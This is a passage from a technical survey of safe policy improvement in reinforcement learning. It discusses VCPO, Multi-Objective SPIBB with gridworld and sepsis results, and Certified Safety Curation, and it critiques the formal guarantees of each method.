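$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \min(W_i, 8)\,(R_i - b)\,g_i, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i W_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i W_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$. The baseline $b$ reduces the variance of the update and depends most on answers with both a large weight and a large gradient. The method uses the uncapped weights to compute the effective sample size, since capping would hide the warning.

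The table compares VCPO with training that waits for fresh answers.

| Test | Greatest age of answers, in updates | Accuracy, fresh answers | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, fresh answers | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown arithmetic | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

Training remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old. In a separate test with answers up to 12 updates old, most alternative methods collapsed. Removing either the learning-rate rule or the baseline made training less robust.

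VCPO stabilises training but does not measure harm. A low effective sample size shrinks the next step but does not prevent it, and many small steps can still lead to a very different policy. Each weight also compares the model with a recent version of itself rather than with a policy known to be safe, so the effective sample size can stay high throughout training while the model moves steadily towards harmful behaviour. Both POIS and VCPO can produce a candidate policy, which then needs one safety test on data not used in training.

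### Several objectives and a known baseline

Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy that is no worse than the current one. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applies this requirement separately to each objective, such as return and safety. The user's preferences determine which objectives the search prioritizes, but a large gain on one cannot offset a loss on another.

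They compare two methods. The importance-sampling method finds a candidate on training data and computes a lower bound for each objective on a separate safety set, with the failure probability divided among the objectives. The baseline-anchored method uses no importance weights. It estimates a model of the environment from the log and lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where the log has enough data:

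$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{in every situation } s.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy, and $e(s,a)$ bounds the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$. This bound shrinks as the action appears more often in the data. The new policy must also do at least as well as the baseline on every objective, as estimated by the model.

Satija and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random gridworlds with pits to avoid, using logs of 10 to 2,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.1$. On average, both kept the rate of unsafe policies below 10%, whatever the size of the log. Optimising the weighted sum of objectives without safety constraints often produced unsafe policies at every log size. With tuned settings, the baseline-anchored method improved on the baseline more than the importance-sampling method did with the same amount of data.

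They also used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. One objective gave 100 for survival and −100 for death. The other charged 10 each time a policy chose a treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in similar situations. These are the estimates when the user cares only about survival:

| Policy | Survival score | Charge for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
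| No safety constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Baseline-anchored | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance-sampling test | 65.95 | 13.4 |

The score of 97.7 would mean that almost nobody dies, but about 14% of the patients in these records did, so the estimate is probably wrong. The importance-sampling method's score was 65.95 on all ten random splits of the data, the same figure Satija and colleagues report for the clinicians elsewhere in the paper. The test therefore probably rejected every candidate and kept the clinicians' policy.

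The formal guarantees are weaker than these results suggest. For the baseline-anchored method, the theorem limits the loss on each objective to $\varepsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is $100\,\varepsilon v_{\max}$. The values of two policies can't differ by more than $2v_{\max}$, so the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02. Two of the three fixed settings in the gridworlds were 0.1 and 1. In the sepsis study, Satija and colleagues set $\delta = 1$ for this method and tuned only $\varepsilon$, which leaves no probabilistic guarantee.

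The importance-sampling method has a different gap in its guarantee. It mixes the candidate with the baseline in ten proportions, tests all ten mixtures on the same safety set, and returns the best one that passes. Dividing $\delta$ among the objectives does not account for the ten attempts, so the general limit on the failure probability is $10\delta$, or 100% at $\delta = 0.1$. The t-test it uses is also approximate. The observed failure rate stayed low, probably because the mixtures are similar.

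Testing the mixtures in a fixed order would close this gap without reducing $\delta$ for each attempt. The user tests one mixture at a time, stops at the first failure, and deploys the last mixture that passed. This procedure can deploy an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe mixture in the order passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ under a strict test. If the baseline is comfortably within a cost budget, it makes sense to start with the mixture closest to the baseline.

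### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, September 2026) applies the fixed-order rule to the data a policy learns from. A labeller picks the safer clip in each pair of short clips, and a model learns from these choices to score situations, so the method needs no cost for each step. An episode's score is the average over its situations. The method keeps the highest-scoring episodes and trains a policy to imitate them.

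The labeller checks whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes exceeded the cost budget, and the method uses these labels to decide how many episodes to keep. It first tests the top 15% of all episodes, then larger selections, up to the top 70%. Each test's null hypothesis is that more than 25% of the selected episodes are unsafe, and the method stops at the first selection for which it cannot reject that hypothesis at $\delta = 0.1$. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%, and the first test passes only if no more than about four of them are unsafe. If it fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

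The probability of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. In simulations with 2,000 fresh draws of labels for each setting, the highest observed rate was 7.8%. As with the safety test, the 10% limit applies to all draws, including those that produce no certificate, so more than 10% of the certificates issued can be wrong. For the simulated Ant robot, every selection was more than 25% unsafe. The method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong.

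The trained policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated control tasks, but the method certified the training data for only four. Imitating all the episodes known to be safe also met the budget on 12 tasks, although it needed a label for every episode. Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting individual steps by their estimated safety instead of selecting whole episodes. Even with exact safety values, this produced costs as high as 235 against a budget of 20. They explain that avoiding harm often takes a sequence of actions, which step-by-step weighting breaks up.

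The certificate covers only the training data, so the trained policy can still exceed the cost budget. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The policy imitates the episodes imperfectly, and small mistakes can lead it into situations they never contained. Haroon and Fleming therefore also ran the trained policies and computed an empirical Bernstein bound on their expected cost. For ten of the 15 tasks, this bound was within budget in every repetition. This second test certifies the policy itself but requires running it first.
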